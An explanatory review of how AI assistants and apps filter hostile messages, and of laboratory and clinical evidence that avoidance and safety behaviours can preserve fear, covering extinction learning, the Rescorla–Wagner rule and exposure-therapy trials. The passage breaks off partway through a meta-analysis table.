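# Protective content filtering by AI assistants and the evidence on avoidance

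## What protective filters do and why avoidance is the worry

A protective filter is software that warns about, softens, demotes or hides content or messages to spare its user distress. Blocking accounts and muting keywords are crude versions. An AI assistant that reads a person's messages can remove the hostile part of a message and pass on the rest. Suppose a woman's former partner writes: "Three years of your lies and you still can't turn up on time. Are you picking the kids up on Friday or not?" Her assistant shows her only the question about Friday, so she can answer it without reading the insults. Such products are already on sale. BestInterest, an app for separated parents, is marketed as a way to "filter and neutralize" hostile messages before the user sees them.

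The assistant has spared her an insult, but it is harder to say whether it has done her good. Clinical psychologists have long held that avoidance tends to make distress last. Avoidance means anything a person does, or has done for them, to keep away from something that distresses them. The clinical argument was developed for phobias and trauma, not text messages, so it is unclear how well it applies to an assistant.

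### How much a filter withholds

Filters differ first in strength. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest, with the Friday message as the example.

| Form | What the software does | What the user still knows |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Puts a notice in front of the message: "This may upset you" | That a message came and who sent it; every word, if she opens it |
| Describe | Names the content: "Insults, and a question about Friday" | The kind of content before she chooses; every word, if she opens it |
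| Blur | Covers the hostile sentence, or part of an image | That something lies under the blur, and everything around it; the rest, if she uncovers it |
| Rewrite or summarise | Passes on a milder or shorter version | The practical content as the software understood it; not the tone or the insult, unless the original stays within reach |
| Demote | Moves the message far down the list | Everything, if she scrolls far enough; otherwise nothing, including the question |
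| Hide | Removes the message | That something came, if a placeholder remains; otherwise nothing |
| Block the sender | Refuses everything from him | That she has blocked him; nothing he sends afterwards |

A content warning that doesn't describe the material leaves the reader guessing. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed twelve people who find ordinary online content distressing. One of them, who has a severe phobia of centipedes, complained that Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" tag could mean anything. But a detailed warning might itself set off the reaction it warns about. Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings*, sorted 2,209 warnings into 14 categories, from violence to flashing lights. They observe that warnings in health settings are less detailed than those in the arts for this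 reason. The risk is a particular concern with trigger warnings, which are notices that upcoming material may stir distressing memories or emotions.

Stronger filters replace content. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that can blur the food in a photograph for someone recovering from binge eating, redraw it as an Impressionist painting, or remove it and fill in the background. They weigh each technique by how much of the original meaning survives, how close the distressing element stays to its original form, and how natural the result looks. These aims conflict. A black rectangle over the plate is ugly but makes it clear that something is missing. Painting the plate out gives a natural-looking but false picture, which is one reason DIY-MOD labels everything it changes "Modified".

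Like the painted-out plate, the summary of the Friday message is accurate but doesn't show that anything was left out. So how much a filter withholds is a poor guide to how much the user knows about the filtering. Blocking withholds the most, but the woman knows she has done it, whereas an unlabelled summary withholds less but may leave her believing she has read the message. Blocking has other drawbacks, which Rashed and Jahanbakhsh collect from earlier research. Harassers can treat a block as a badge of honour, and the person who blocks can no longer watch for threats.

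### Who decided to filter

A requested filter starts with what the user wants. People can tell DIY-MOD, for instance, that close-up pictures of spiders trouble them but distant ones do not. They also say how strongly they react and choose whether the filter lasts a day, a week or indefinitely.

A default filter runs until the user turns it off, and presumably many users never look for the setting. Apple's *Text Message Filtering & Privacy* describes one that is on by default in Brazil and India, though it sorts texts from unknown senders without regard to distress. An unannounced filter runs without the user's knowledge. For example, in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid hostile posts from volunteers' feeds and let the posts below move up to fill the gap.

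Some filters start with a default setting and adjust it to each user. One is PRISM, a hate-speech filter described in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026). It gives every new user the median sensitivity of the population and keeps a threshold *t* for each of ten qualities, such as insult and violence. When the user flags a post whose severity *s* is below the threshold, the threshold becomes (1 − α)*t* + α*s*. The learning rate α is about 0.3 for a newcomer and falls to 0.1 after 100 posts. If a newcomer with a threshold of 0.50 flags a post of severity 0.30, the threshold drops to about 0.44, which makes the filter stricter.

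Leaving a post unflagged can raise the threshold again, but only if the post's severity exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1. A working version that hid everything above the threshold would therefore tighten easily and hardly ever loosen, because it would hide the posts that the user would have to see and tolerate before the filter could relax. The psychological argument against avoidance is that much the same thing happens in people.

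### Less distress, or fear that lasts

The case for filtering is that people cannot be upset by what they do not see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues find this intuition behind much content regulation: toxic posts affect people through what they communicate, so removing them should improve mental health and may also leave people with a kinder picture of the world. The case is stronger because of rumination, which is repetitive, passive dwelling on distress, its causes and its consequences. The woman reads the insult in a few seconds but may go over it all evening. Dwelling on something distressing is different from facing it, so an argument for facing it does not justify dwelling on it.

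Clinical psychology predicts the opposite. Avoidance can reduce fear in the short term but make it worse in the long term, according to the American Psychological Association's *What is Exposure Therapy?* One explanation is negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it brings relief by taking away something unpleasant ("negative" refers to the taking away). *Distress Intolerance Is Associated With a Greater Reward Positivity* (2026) gives the everyday example of fastening a seatbelt to stop the reminder noise.

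The psychologist Orval Mowrer built his two-factor theory of avoidance on this idea, and *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) sets out the theory's steps. A neutral cue is paired with something painful until the cue alone arouses fear. Escaping the cue then brings relief, which makes the person more likely to escape the same way next time. For the woman, the cue is her former partner's name on the screen, and the escape is letting the assistant deal with it.

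The theory does not explain everything. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which dogs had learned to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer previously paired with shocks. The dogs kept jumping when the experimenters repeatedly played the buzzer without shocks, which normally reduces fear. If people do the same, a user may keep a filter on long after the fear that prompted it has faded. The theory also implies that a patient who leaves a treatment session while still frightened is learning to escape, but studies found similar improvement whether patients stopped when their fear was high or low.

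A second explanation, which does not depend on relief, is that people who avoid something gather no evidence about it that could correct a mistaken belief. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had online volunteers draw coloured balls from two bags with identical contents, but arranged the early draws so that one bag seemed better. Signs of the false preference lasted when the volunteers were trying to avoid losses, but not when they were trying to win money. The experiment shows how a false belief can survive, but it provides little evidence about strong fear because the stakes were tiny.

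The two explanations apply differently when a filter hides a message without telling the user. A woman who does not know the message came feels no relief at not seeing it, so nothing rewards avoidance. But she still misses the evidence that she could have read it without harm.

That evidence drives extinction, the weakening of a learned fear when the feared cue keeps appearing and nothing bad follows. In the standard example, which *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2016) repeats, fear of a tone that once came with an electric shock subsides when the tone is played often enough without the shock. Exposure therapy uses extinction by having a person repeatedly face a feared but safe thing until the fear weakens. Therapist and client first rank the feared situations. For someone with social anxiety, as *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) explains,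 the list might run from meeting two or three friends to giving a public talk.

In extinction, the patient learns a second association, between the cue and safety, which competes with the old fear but does not erase it. According to *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (2025), about 30% of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) still report symptoms at a clinical level after the treatment.

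A filter rarely takes a person out of a situation altogether, so it is closer to a safety behaviour than to outright avoidance. A safety behaviour is a precaution taken to prevent a feared outcome or to make a feared situation bearable. *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism* (2024) contrasts a socially anxious person who skips an event with one who goes but speaks little and avoids eye contact. The woman who reads only summaries resembles the one who goes. She still deals with her former partner, but if all goes well, she may credit the summaries and remain just as afraid of his actual words.

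*Development and Validation of the Safety Behavior Assessment Form-PTSD Scale* (2025) lists reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking to be told that a feared thing is not true, as a safety behaviour. An assistant makes this easy because a user can ask whether someone sounds angry today, ask again an hour later, and get a patient answer each time.

In the worst cases, people organise their lives around avoidance. *Mechanistic Non-Response After Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* (2026) describes such patients, who may shun places, conflict, intimacy or decisions. But the lack of a filter can also restrict someone's life. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed a woman who stayed offline in the months after a miscarriage for fear of what she might see. A filter for pregnancy announcements might have helped her stay in touch with her friends.

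A filter therefore adds avoidance if the user would otherwise have read the message, but may reduce it if she would otherwise have left the platform. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh go further and compare their softened images to the weakened versions of feared things that therapists use. The comparison holds only partly, because a therapist moves the patient on to more frightening versions, while a filter set never to expire can keep the user at the mildest one indefinitely.

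### Reading an effect size

Deciding between the predictions requires measuring distress, and studies do this with different questionnaires. To compare results, researchers state effects in standard deviations (σ), the typical spread of scores between people. An effect of 0.15σ means the average moved by 15% of that spread. If scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 56th percentile, and a shift of 0.5σ would move them to about the 69th.

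Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured a 0.15σ rise in symptoms after six weeks of filtering, equal to 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. For comparison, they cite one experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09σ, and another in which access to the mindfulness app Headspace lowered an index of anxiety and depression by 0.46σ.

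A positive number is a bad result on a symptom scale and a good one on a well-being scale. The margin of error also matters, since an estimate of 0.15σ with a standard error of 0.05 is compatible with anything from roughly 0.05σ to 0.25σ. A small average shift may mean that everyone changed slightly or that a few people changed a lot.

### Threat, reminder or plain unpleasantness

People are right to avoid real dangers, such as the stray lions and earthquake-damaged buildings that Krypotos and colleagues give as examples. Avoidance becomes a problem when it continues in the absence of danger.

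Clinical advice changes when the threat is real and continuing. Leaving an abusive partner does not always end the abuse. *Continuous Traumatic Stress*, a study of women after such separations, takes its central concept from clinicians who worked with victims of violence in apartheid South Africa. They had found that the PTSD diagnosis, which focuses on past events, did not fit people who could expect further attacks. *A Systematic Review on the Effects of Psychosocial Interventions* (2026) relays a related caution that reducing a person's watchfulness may be the wrong goal while that watchfulness still protects them. The review recommends acknowledging the present risk while helping the person tell it apart from past trauma. A filter can work against both aims if it removes the signs of danger along with the insults.

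Exposure therapy addresses harmless reminders of past harm. The Tavistock and Portman NHS Foundation Trust (2020) advises trauma patients that trying to stay in uncomfortable situations is the main way to prove to themselves that nothing bad will happen. This advice is sound only if the situation is in fact safe. It also fits fear better than grief. The interviewee with the centipede phobia reacted to a picture of brain coral in her son's book, and repeated looking could teach her that coral is safe. A pregnancy announcement after a miscarriage hurts because it reminds the reader of a real loss, and she has no false expectation of danger for exposure to correct.

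Ordinary unpleasantness, such as a stranger's sneering comment on a news story, involves neither danger nor a learned fear. The clinical argument against avoidance barely applies, because there is no fear to extinguish. Filtering may still cause people to miss information or lose contact with others, but that is a separate objection and needs its own evidence.

Software that filters hostile posts often relies on a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the share of people who would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive them from a discussion. The score measures wording, but whether a message is a threat, a reminder of past fear or merely an annoyance depends largely on the history between sender and reader. The Friday message could be any of the three. If the former partner is dangerous, his rising anger may be what she most needs to see. If he once frightened her and is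 now only rude, reading his messages in full might slowly make seeing his name on the screen easier to bear. If the two simply dislike each other, she loses little by skipping the first sentence. An assistant with only the text cannot tell which case applies, and the woman may not be sure herself.

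## Laboratory studies of how avoidance preserves fear

In a fear-conditioning experiment, researchers control which signals are dangerous and when the danger ends, so they know both, which no one does in a message thread. They can therefore see how a precaution affects a person's fear after the danger has ended.

### One experiment, phase by phase

The procedure in Vervliet and Indekeu's *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (2015) is typical. Forty young adults took part in two nearly identical experiments. Each chose a shock strength that was uncomfortable but not painful, then watched pictures of an office with a desk lamp. A shock to the forearm came eight or nine seconds after the lamp turned blue, but none came when it turned yellow. The researchers tracked fear by asking the volunteers to rate each lamp color as safe, uncertain or dangerous, and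 by recording how much their palms sweated.

The first phase needed only two shocks, because the researchers had explained the colours beforehand. In the second phase, a red button appeared whenever the lamp lit up, and clicking it while the lamp was blue cancelled the shock. The volunteers' danger ratings fell over eight blue trials, although the risk of a shock was unchanged if they didn't click.

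In the third phase the shocks stopped for good. The researchers also removed the button or, in the second experiment, left it on the screen and asked the volunteers not to click it. Danger ratings and sweating jumped at the blue lamp's first appearance in this phase, then declined over the next 8 or 12 appearances as no shocks followed, a decline known as extinction.

### Protection from extinction

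In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) taught volunteers to fear a cue that signalled a shock and to press a button that prevented the shock. They then showed everyone the cue without shocks, but let only one group press the button. When both groups later saw the cue with no button available, the group that had kept the button still rated a shock as likely and sweated strongly, while the group that had gone without it expected few shocks and sweated little.

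The researchers called this "protection from extinction", meaning that pressing the button preserves the fear. A volunteer who presses the button and feels no shock can conclude either that the cue has become harmless or that the button worked, and she has no evidence favouring the first conclusion.

Wong and Pittig (2021) give an idea of the effect's size in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*. They replaced the button with a scale from 0 to 100, on which a setting of 70 cut the chance of a shock to 30%. About a hundred people took part in each of two experiments. After twelve shock-free trials with the scale, the researchers removed it and asked participants how likely a shock was. Among those with no incentive to avoid less, the gap in expectancy between the feared shape and a harmless one widened by about 45 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 43 in the second. Heavier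 avoidance also predicted more fear. Compared with no avoidance on the last shock-free trial, full avoidance predicted a gap 23 points larger in one experiment and 29 in the other. Avoidance did not predict how much participants sweated.

Some participants in this study earned money for avoiding less. By the end of the shock-free trials, they were about as calm as the others, but Wong and Pittig think the group that earned money had begun to learn that the shape was harmless, while the others were relying on the scale. A user who feels calm with a filter on could be in either state and would have to see some unfiltered messages to find out which.

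The strength of a precaution also seems to matter. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) compared precautions that ruled out the threat with precautions that only reduced it. Those that ruled it out prevented extinction in two experiments. In the second experiment, those that made the threat less severe prevented extinction in only some participants. By analogy, a milder rewrite that still conveys the sender's annoyance may preserve less fear than a summary that omits it entirely, though these experiments did not involve reading messages.

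Unlike the button, a default filter requires no action from the user. The closest study to that case is Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty's *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning*. Volunteers saw the feared cue together with a second signal that had come to mean "no shock". When the cue later appeared alone, the fear returned, so protection can preserve fear even when the person does nothing. In *Competition between an avoidance response and a safety signal*, by Lovibond, Chen and colleagues, volunteers who had already learned that a signal meant safety learned less about a button that also prevented the shock, and those who learned about the button first learned less about the signal. This suggests that people learn about both in the same way.

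### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this competition for credit into a formula in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly a cue predicts harm, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. λ is the level of prediction that the outcome supports, which is zero when nothing bad happens. ΣV is the sum of the predictions from all cues present. The bracketed term, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the person expected. α and β are learning rates that depend on the cue and the outcome.

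Suppose, for illustration, that the woman's fear of her former partner's name is 80, he has stopped insulting her, and the combined learning rate αβ is 0.3. She reads his next message unfiltered and nothing bad happens, so her fear changes by 0.3 × (0 − 80) = −24, to 56. It falls to 39 after the second message and 27 after the third.

If she adds a filter, it acts as a safety signal, which has a negative value. A filter she trusts completely has a value of −80. Together, the name and the filter give a prediction of 80 − 80 = 0, which matches what happens. Because there is no error to learn from, her fear stays at 80 however many civil messages arrive.

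If she half trusts the filter, its value starts at −40, and the name and filter together predict 40. The first civil message lowers both values by 0.3 × 40 = 12, taking the name to 68 and the filter to −52. Learning stops when the values cancel out, with the name at 60 and the filter at −60. She is a little less afraid of him and trusts the filter more than before, because half of what she learned from his civil messages was about the filter. This even split assumes that she learns about both at the same rate.

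| Civil messages read | No filter | Filter at −80 | Filter at −40 | New filter, at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 56 | 80 | 68 | 56 |
| 2 | 39 | 80 | 63 | 46 |
| 3 | 27 | 80 | 61 | 43 |
| Many | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The last column shows a filter with no track record. Under the rule, a filter reaches −80 only if she has had bad experiences without it and calm ones with it. This happens when the sender is hostile and the filter works. So a filter that works better during a bad period preserves more fear afterwards.

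### When the cue never appears

If the software hides the message and the sender's name, there is no trial and the rule does not apply. Her fear stays at 80, as it does with the fully trusted filter, although with that filter she sees the messages and learns nothing from them. The difference matters when a filter is imperfect. If a filter hides nine civil messages in ten and shows the tenth unchanged, extinction is only slowed, and her fear takes thirty messages to fall to 27 instead of three. A filter at −80 that softens all thirty messages leaves her fear at 80.

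In *Avoidance of learnt fear*, Wong, Wirth and Pittig (2022) distinguish actions that prevent the harm from actions that prevent the cue, and note that researchers have rarely studied the second kind in people. They describe a gambling task in which one deck paid better but also brought up a picture that had earlier come with shocks. Players tended to choose the poorer deck even though the shocks had stopped, so they earned less and missed the chance to learn that the picture was harmless. In a virtual museum, people afraid of spiders were less likely to enter rooms with spider pictures.

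The review also reports that people can come to fear something that merely signals a feared cue, and one study found this effect to be stronger in people with PTSD. A filter's placeholder, such as a label reading "message hidden", could perhaps become upsetting in the same way, though the review doesn't discuss software.

### Where the rule fails

Fear can return after extinction even when nothing bad happens. The rule leaves this out because it treats extinction as simple unlearning, so fear that has dropped to 27 stays there until something bad happens. Labrenz, Woud and colleagues (2022), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, list three occasions when fear returns: after time has passed, in new surroundings, and after an unexpected encounter with the original harm. Wong and Pittig suggest that removing a precaution may itself count as new surroundings, which would explain part of the fear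 that returned in their study. If so, some fear that seems to have been preserved had weakened and then come back.

The rule's second failure concerns the sum ΣV. George, Haddon and Griffiths (2024), in *Absence of Differential Protection From Extinction in Human Causal Learning*, tested it with the food diary of an imaginary patient, Mrs. X. Students first learned that each of four foods gave her a severe allergic reaction, and then that one of them, A, had become harmless. She then ate A with B, and C with D, and had no reaction to either meal. If each food starts at 80 and A has fallen to zero, then under the rule the first meal of each pair should lower B by 24 and D by 48, because C and D together predicted a much worse reaction. The students' ratings of B and D did not differ. Four more experiments, most of them with changes designed to favor the rule, had the same result.

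George and colleagues describe mixed results from fear experiments with people. In the study by Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty, a feared cue presented with a second cue during extinction stayed as frightening as a cue that was still followed by shocks. This happened whether the second cue signalled safety or danger, although the rule predicts that a danger signal should deepen extinction. Two later studies, in which the researchers first extinguished each cue on its own, did find deeper extinction with a second feared cue, at least as measured by the volunteers' sweating. Results with animals are also mixed. In rats and pigeons, a safety signal protected a cue from extinction more than a neutral cue did, as the rule predicts, but in other animal experiments a second cue that predicted the outcome hindered extinction.

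One explanation for the rule's failures is that people treat a combination as distinct from its components, so what they learn about it carries over only partly to them. She would then treat "his name with the filter" and "his name without it" as different situations, however much she trusts the filter. This makes the contrast between −80 and −40 the least secure part of the worked example. There is better support for the claim that learning under protection transfers poorly to life without it, since both accounts predict this and the button experiments found it.

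### Avoidance that costs nothing

In a fourth phase, after the extinction trials, Vervliet and Indekeu made the button available again, still without shocks, and the volunteers resumed clicking. They clicked less than they had during training, but still more at the blue lamp than at the yellow one. When the researchers withdrew the button once more, danger ratings for the blue lamp rose above the level to which extinction had lowered them, even though no shock had come since the second phase. Sweating did not rise selectively for the blue lamp.

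The volunteers still rated blue as more dangerous than yellow at the end of the third phase, so the habit had not clearly outlived the fear. The researchers name this incomplete extinction as their main limitation. A little remaining fear may be enough to restart a precaution that has no drawbacks.

The clicking may instead have had little to do with fear. Wong and Pittig's unpaid participants often avoided the harmless shape too, even though they correctly expected no shock from it. The researchers call this a "why not" strategy, and they cite a study in which people rarely or never avoided after extinction when avoiding had a downside. Heavy use of a filter that has no downside for the user is therefore weak evidence that the user is afraid.

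Pointless precautions can be harmful, however. According to van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, people may credit the precaution for their safety. A filter broad enough to cover ordinary messages could make some users think those messages are dangerous.

An automatic filter takes even less effort than the red button. The volunteers had to click within two seconds every time, whereas a filter needs one decision, or none if it is on by default. Each time, a volunteer could at least have tried not clicking. With a filter, the user may miss something, such as a question about Friday, and never notice.

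Encouragingly, volunteers who had left a visible button alone on request cut back their clicking more than those in the other experiment, whose button had disappeared. People may learn more from choosing not to use a precaution than from losing it, although this comparison is between two separate groups of twenty.

### When avoidance has a price

The clearest contrary result comes from *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers, 2024). The researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then played a tone that ended in a foot shock. Some rats could escape the shock by stepping onto a platform, but they could not reach the lever from there. Each of these rats had a partner that received the same shocks but had no platform. The researchers then stopped the shocks and measured how much the rats froze and how much less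 they pressed the lever when the tone sounded.

Across three experiments, fear declined similarly in both groups. In the second, the researchers left the platform in place and made a preregistered prediction that it would hinder extinction, but it did not. The rats soon spent less time on the platform, presumably because staying there meant missing food, so they heard the tone without its protection. The researchers suspect that the missed food explains the result. They also note that they tested only males and trained them for two days. In earlier work with ten days of training, about a quarter of the rats kept avoiding.

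The results in people are less clear than those in rats. Wong and Pittig paid half their participants to avoid less, up to 4 cents a trial in the first experiment and an amount matched to each person's dislike of the shock in the second. The paid participants avoided less, and their expectation of a shock fell further during the shock-free trials. But when the scale disappeared, their fear rebounded nearly as much as the unpaid participants' did. The rebound was 11 points smaller in one experiment and 8 in the other, differences that chance could easily produce. Wong and Pittig suspect that people who avoided even partially could still credit the avoidance for their safety. An earlier study by Pittig found that payment did reduce how much avoidance preserved fear, so the evidence on paying people to avoid less is mixed.

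Safety signals do not always prolong avoidance. In *Acquisition and Extinction of Human Avoidance Behavior*, Sheynin, Beck and colleagues (2014) had 122 students pilot a spaceship in a video game. The students could hide from bombs that took away points, but they could not score while hiding. For half of them, two lights came on between attacks to show that no bomb was due. Once the bombs stopped, these students gave up hiding more readily than the others. The lights marked times when there was nothing to fear, whereas the signal in the shock experiments appeared alongside the feared cue and seemed to cancel it. A filter that covers a message resembles the signal in the shock experiments. The bombs took away only points, so the results are weak evidence about strong fear.

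### From shocks to messages

The volunteers in these studies were mostly healthy students, the shocks were mild, and the test usually came minutes after the training. Labrenz and colleagues add that pressing a button only crudely resembles what patients do, such as lifting a suitcase only with every muscle tensed. Most human fear-conditioning research does not include avoidance, according to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*. The experiments can show that a precaution is able to preserve fear, but a 45-point jump in shock expectancy cannot be translated into an amount of everyday anxiety. Results with patients in exposure therapy are more mixed.

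The use of coloured lamps and shapes is less of a problem than it seems, because people readily learn to avoid things for what they mean. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers sorted eight arbitrary symbols into two groups. The experimenters then paired one symbol with a shock that the volunteers could cancel by pressing a button. The volunteers also pressed the button for other symbols in the same group, which had never been paired with a shock. A name or a photograph could plausibly come to seem threatening in a similar way.

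The harder problem is that in a hostile message the cue and the harm arrive together, whereas the experimenters could present the lamp without the shock. Extinction applies to a photograph of a spider, or to a civil message from someone who used to be cruel, because nothing bad follows the cue. It does not apply in the same way to an insult, because reading the insult is itself the harm.

Extinction is therefore no argument for reading abuse that is still going on. In all these studies, the experimenters had switched off the shocks first. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, if the woman's fear has fallen to 27 after three civil messages and the fourth is as vicious as the old ones (λ = 80), her fear rises to about 43. If every message is vicious, reading them all keeps her fear at 80.

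A volunteer who always clicked could learn that the shocks had ended only by not clicking and risking one. A filter's user doesn't have to take that risk if the software keeps the messages it hides, because it can report whether any of the last twenty contained anything hostile.

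## Clinical trials of safety behaviours in exposure therapy

Someone with panic disorder can live through 25 panic attacks and still expect the next one to be fatal. *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety* (Blakey and Abramowitz, 2016) describes an explanation that the psychologist Paul Salkovskis offered in 1991. During each attack the patient does something to stay safe, such as slowing their breathing, and afterwards regards the attack as a near miss. Because they credit the breathing with saving them, they go on believing that panic kills. Salkovskis and his colleagues therefore advised therapists to eliminate any safety behaviour that might be maintaining such a belief.

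The shock experiments found the same pattern with buttons and lamps. Trials of exposure therapy test whether it holds for fears people already have, and their results are much less consistent.

### How a precaution could spoil exposure

In 2008, Mark Powers and his colleagues tested the idea of misplaced credit by giving claustrophobic students a vitamin C tablet before half an hour of exposure to their fear. As Blakey and Abramowitz recount, the researchers told some students that the tablet was a sedative that would make the session easier, others that it was a stimulant that would make it harder, and the rest that it was a placebo. A week later, fear had returned only among those who believed they had taken a sedative. They had also gained less confidence in their ability to cope, which statistically accounted for the return of fear.

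A precaution may also distract the patient from noticing that nothing bad is happening. In an experiment reported in *Fear Activation* (Telch, 2004), claustrophobic people who had to compare sounds during exposure lost less of their fear than people who had no such task. But lighter distraction can have the opposite effect. *A Multi-method Investigation of the Acquisition and Treatment of Pathological Fear* (Lancaster, 2017) lists two small experiments in which people afraid of blood and injections chatted with the experimenter about something else while facing pictures of wounds and a syringe of stage blood. They lost more fear than people who didn't chat, and in the earlier experiment the advantage remained a month later.

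Another explanation is that safety behaviours make a safe outcome less surprising, so people learn less from it. Blakey and Abramowitz imagine a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who has unwanted urges to push her husband off a cliff. If she hikes with her hands in her pockets, his safe return won't surprise her. The best evidence they cite is a 2013 trial by Brett Deacon and colleagues with 120 people who feared the bodily sensations of anxiety. Some hyperventilated for three one-minute spells, with slow breathing and a long rest after each. Others continued without rests until they put the chance of the feared outcome at 5%. A week later, about two thirds of those who had rested tolerated the fear less well than before, compared with 10% of those who had kept going. The second group also did more hyperventilating, however, so the relaxation may not explain the whole difference.

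People may treat a precaution as evidence of danger. Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2012), in *Behavior as information*, gave patients and healthy volunteers short stories in which the situation was safe or dangerous and the character did or didn't take precautions. The patients inferred danger from the precautions even when the situation was safe, but the healthy volunteers did not.

### The claustrophobia chamber

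The most striking evidence against safety behaviours comes from Powers, Smits and Telch (2004). They assigned 72 claustrophobic people to five groups, three of which spent six five-minute periods in a small closed chamber. The first of these three groups had no aids. The second could open a small window, have the door unlocked or talk to the experimenter by radio, but only if they felt they needed to. The third had to use at least one of these aids. The other two groups received a placebo treatment or stayed on a waiting list.

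Afterwards, 94% of the people without aids met the researchers' standard for good functioning, compared with 45% of those who had aids available and 44% of those who used them. In the placebo group 25% met it, and on the waiting list nobody did. Knowing that aids were available therefore reduced the benefit of treatment about as much as using them. If this held for filters, someone who reads every message in full might still learn less because they know they could hide it with one tap.

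It may not hold even for claustrophobia. Sy, Dixon and colleagues (2011), in *Failure to replicate the deleterious effects of safety behaviors in exposure therapy*, repeated the comparison with 58 claustrophobic students and the same three aids. All three groups improved substantially, with no difference in how much their fear fell. However, a later re-analysis of data from 39 of these students, *The effects of safety behavior availability versus utilization on inhibitory learning* (2019), found that aids interfered more with learning when they were merely available than when the students had to use them.

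The original trial had only about fifteen people in each chamber group, and small trials often produce large differences that later shrink. However, Sloan and Telch (2002), in *The effects of safety-seeking behavior and guided threat reappraisal on fear reduction*, had also found that optional aids did harm, both straight after treatment and two weeks later. Both studies came from Michael Telch's group at the University of Texas, so the 2002 result does not independently confirm the 2004 one.

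### Judicious use

In *Safety behaviour* (2008), Jack Rachman, Adam Radomsky and Roz Shafran challenged the blanket ban on safety behaviours. They accepted that precautions can interfere with therapy but argued for their "judicious use", especially early in treatment. Exposure is frightening, and some people refuse it or drop out. If gloves make a patient willing to touch a doorknob, she may learn more than she would by staying at home, and the therapist can take the gloves away later.

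In two vignette studies that Blakey and Abramowitz review, with 469 and 526 participants, people who read descriptions of exposure found it more acceptable if it allowed safety behaviours at first and then phased them out. But most of these readers weren't seeking treatment, and people who go through exposure seem to care less about whether it allows safety behaviours. Claustrophobic students rated it equally acceptable with and without aids, as did spider-fearful students with and without protective clothing.

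People approach what they fear sooner when they take precautions. Students afraid of snakes came closer to one during the first 15 minutes if they wore protective gear such as gloves and goggles, but those without it had caught up by the end of the 45-minute session. In *Examining the effects of safety behaviours on fear reduction during exposure*, Hood (2021) studied 43 people afraid of spiders and likewise found no difference in how much fear they lost with or without precautions. But Blakey and Abramowitz report that a week later, those who had used precautions no longer came as close to the spider as they had at the end of the session, while the others kept their gains.

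The most direct test of the proposal is a trial by Blakey, Abramowitz and colleagues (2019), *A randomized controlled trial of the judicious use of safety behaviors*. They randomly assigned 60 adults with clinically significant fear of spiders to exposure either without safety behaviours or with judicious use of them. Both groups had four sessions over two weeks. In the group without safety behaviours, according to the registry entry, Veeva's *The effects of safety seeking behaviors during exposure therapy for adults*, therapists spent the first hour assessing the person's safety behaviours, explaining the treatment and planning it. Each of the other three sessions included half an hour with a live tarantula, and the last also covered relapse prevention.

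Both groups improved greatly and kept their gains a month later. Their outcomes did not differ significantly, so the precautions did no detectable harm. The groups also did not differ in how acceptable or tolerable they found the treatment, although allowing precautions was supposed to make it more so. With about thirty people in each group, the margin of error is roughly half a standard deviation either way. A difference as large as the one in the claustrophobia chamber is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

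### Fading the precautions

Rachman and his colleagues wanted precautions used "only for a limited period", but researchers have rarely tested withdrawing them. Lancaster found about 26 studies in which researchers added precautions to exposure, but they then faded them out in only two. In one, 60 people with a spider phobia had two hours of exposure and listened to a tape about world geography during the first hour. In the other, 33 claustrophobic people gradually gave up the chamber's window, radio and unlatched door. Neither study found that the temporary help affected the outcome.

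Neither trial could show whether fading out safety behaviours matters, because neither had a group that kept using them to the end. MedPath's *Use of safety behaviors in exposure therapy for arachnophobia* describes a newer trial that has such a group, along with one that fades them out and one that uses none. According to Decentrialz's entry of the same title, the trial enrolled 59 people afraid of spiders and ended in April 2020. Its results do not seem to have been published.

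### Adding is not the reverse of removing

Two meta-analyses pool the trials. Ann Meulders and colleagues published one in 2016 and called the evidence inconclusive. Adding safety behaviours to exposure had no significant effect, while removing them had a benefit of borderline significance. Lancaster criticised that analysis for including experiments in which the same people tried both conditions, since what they learned in one could carry over to the other. The analysis also used only one outcome from each study and mixed two ways of testing people.

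The last point is very important for filters. Some studies measure fear while one group still has its precautions, which may comfort people without having changed their fear. Lancaster separated these studies from those that tested both groups under the same conditions. The table gives the main results in σ, with a small correction for sample size. A positive number means that people with more precautions ended up with worse symptoms.

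| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Effect (σ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding precautions, one group still has them when tested | 12 | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.02 |
| Adding precautions, both groups tested on equal terms | 30 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| – for specific phobias | 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
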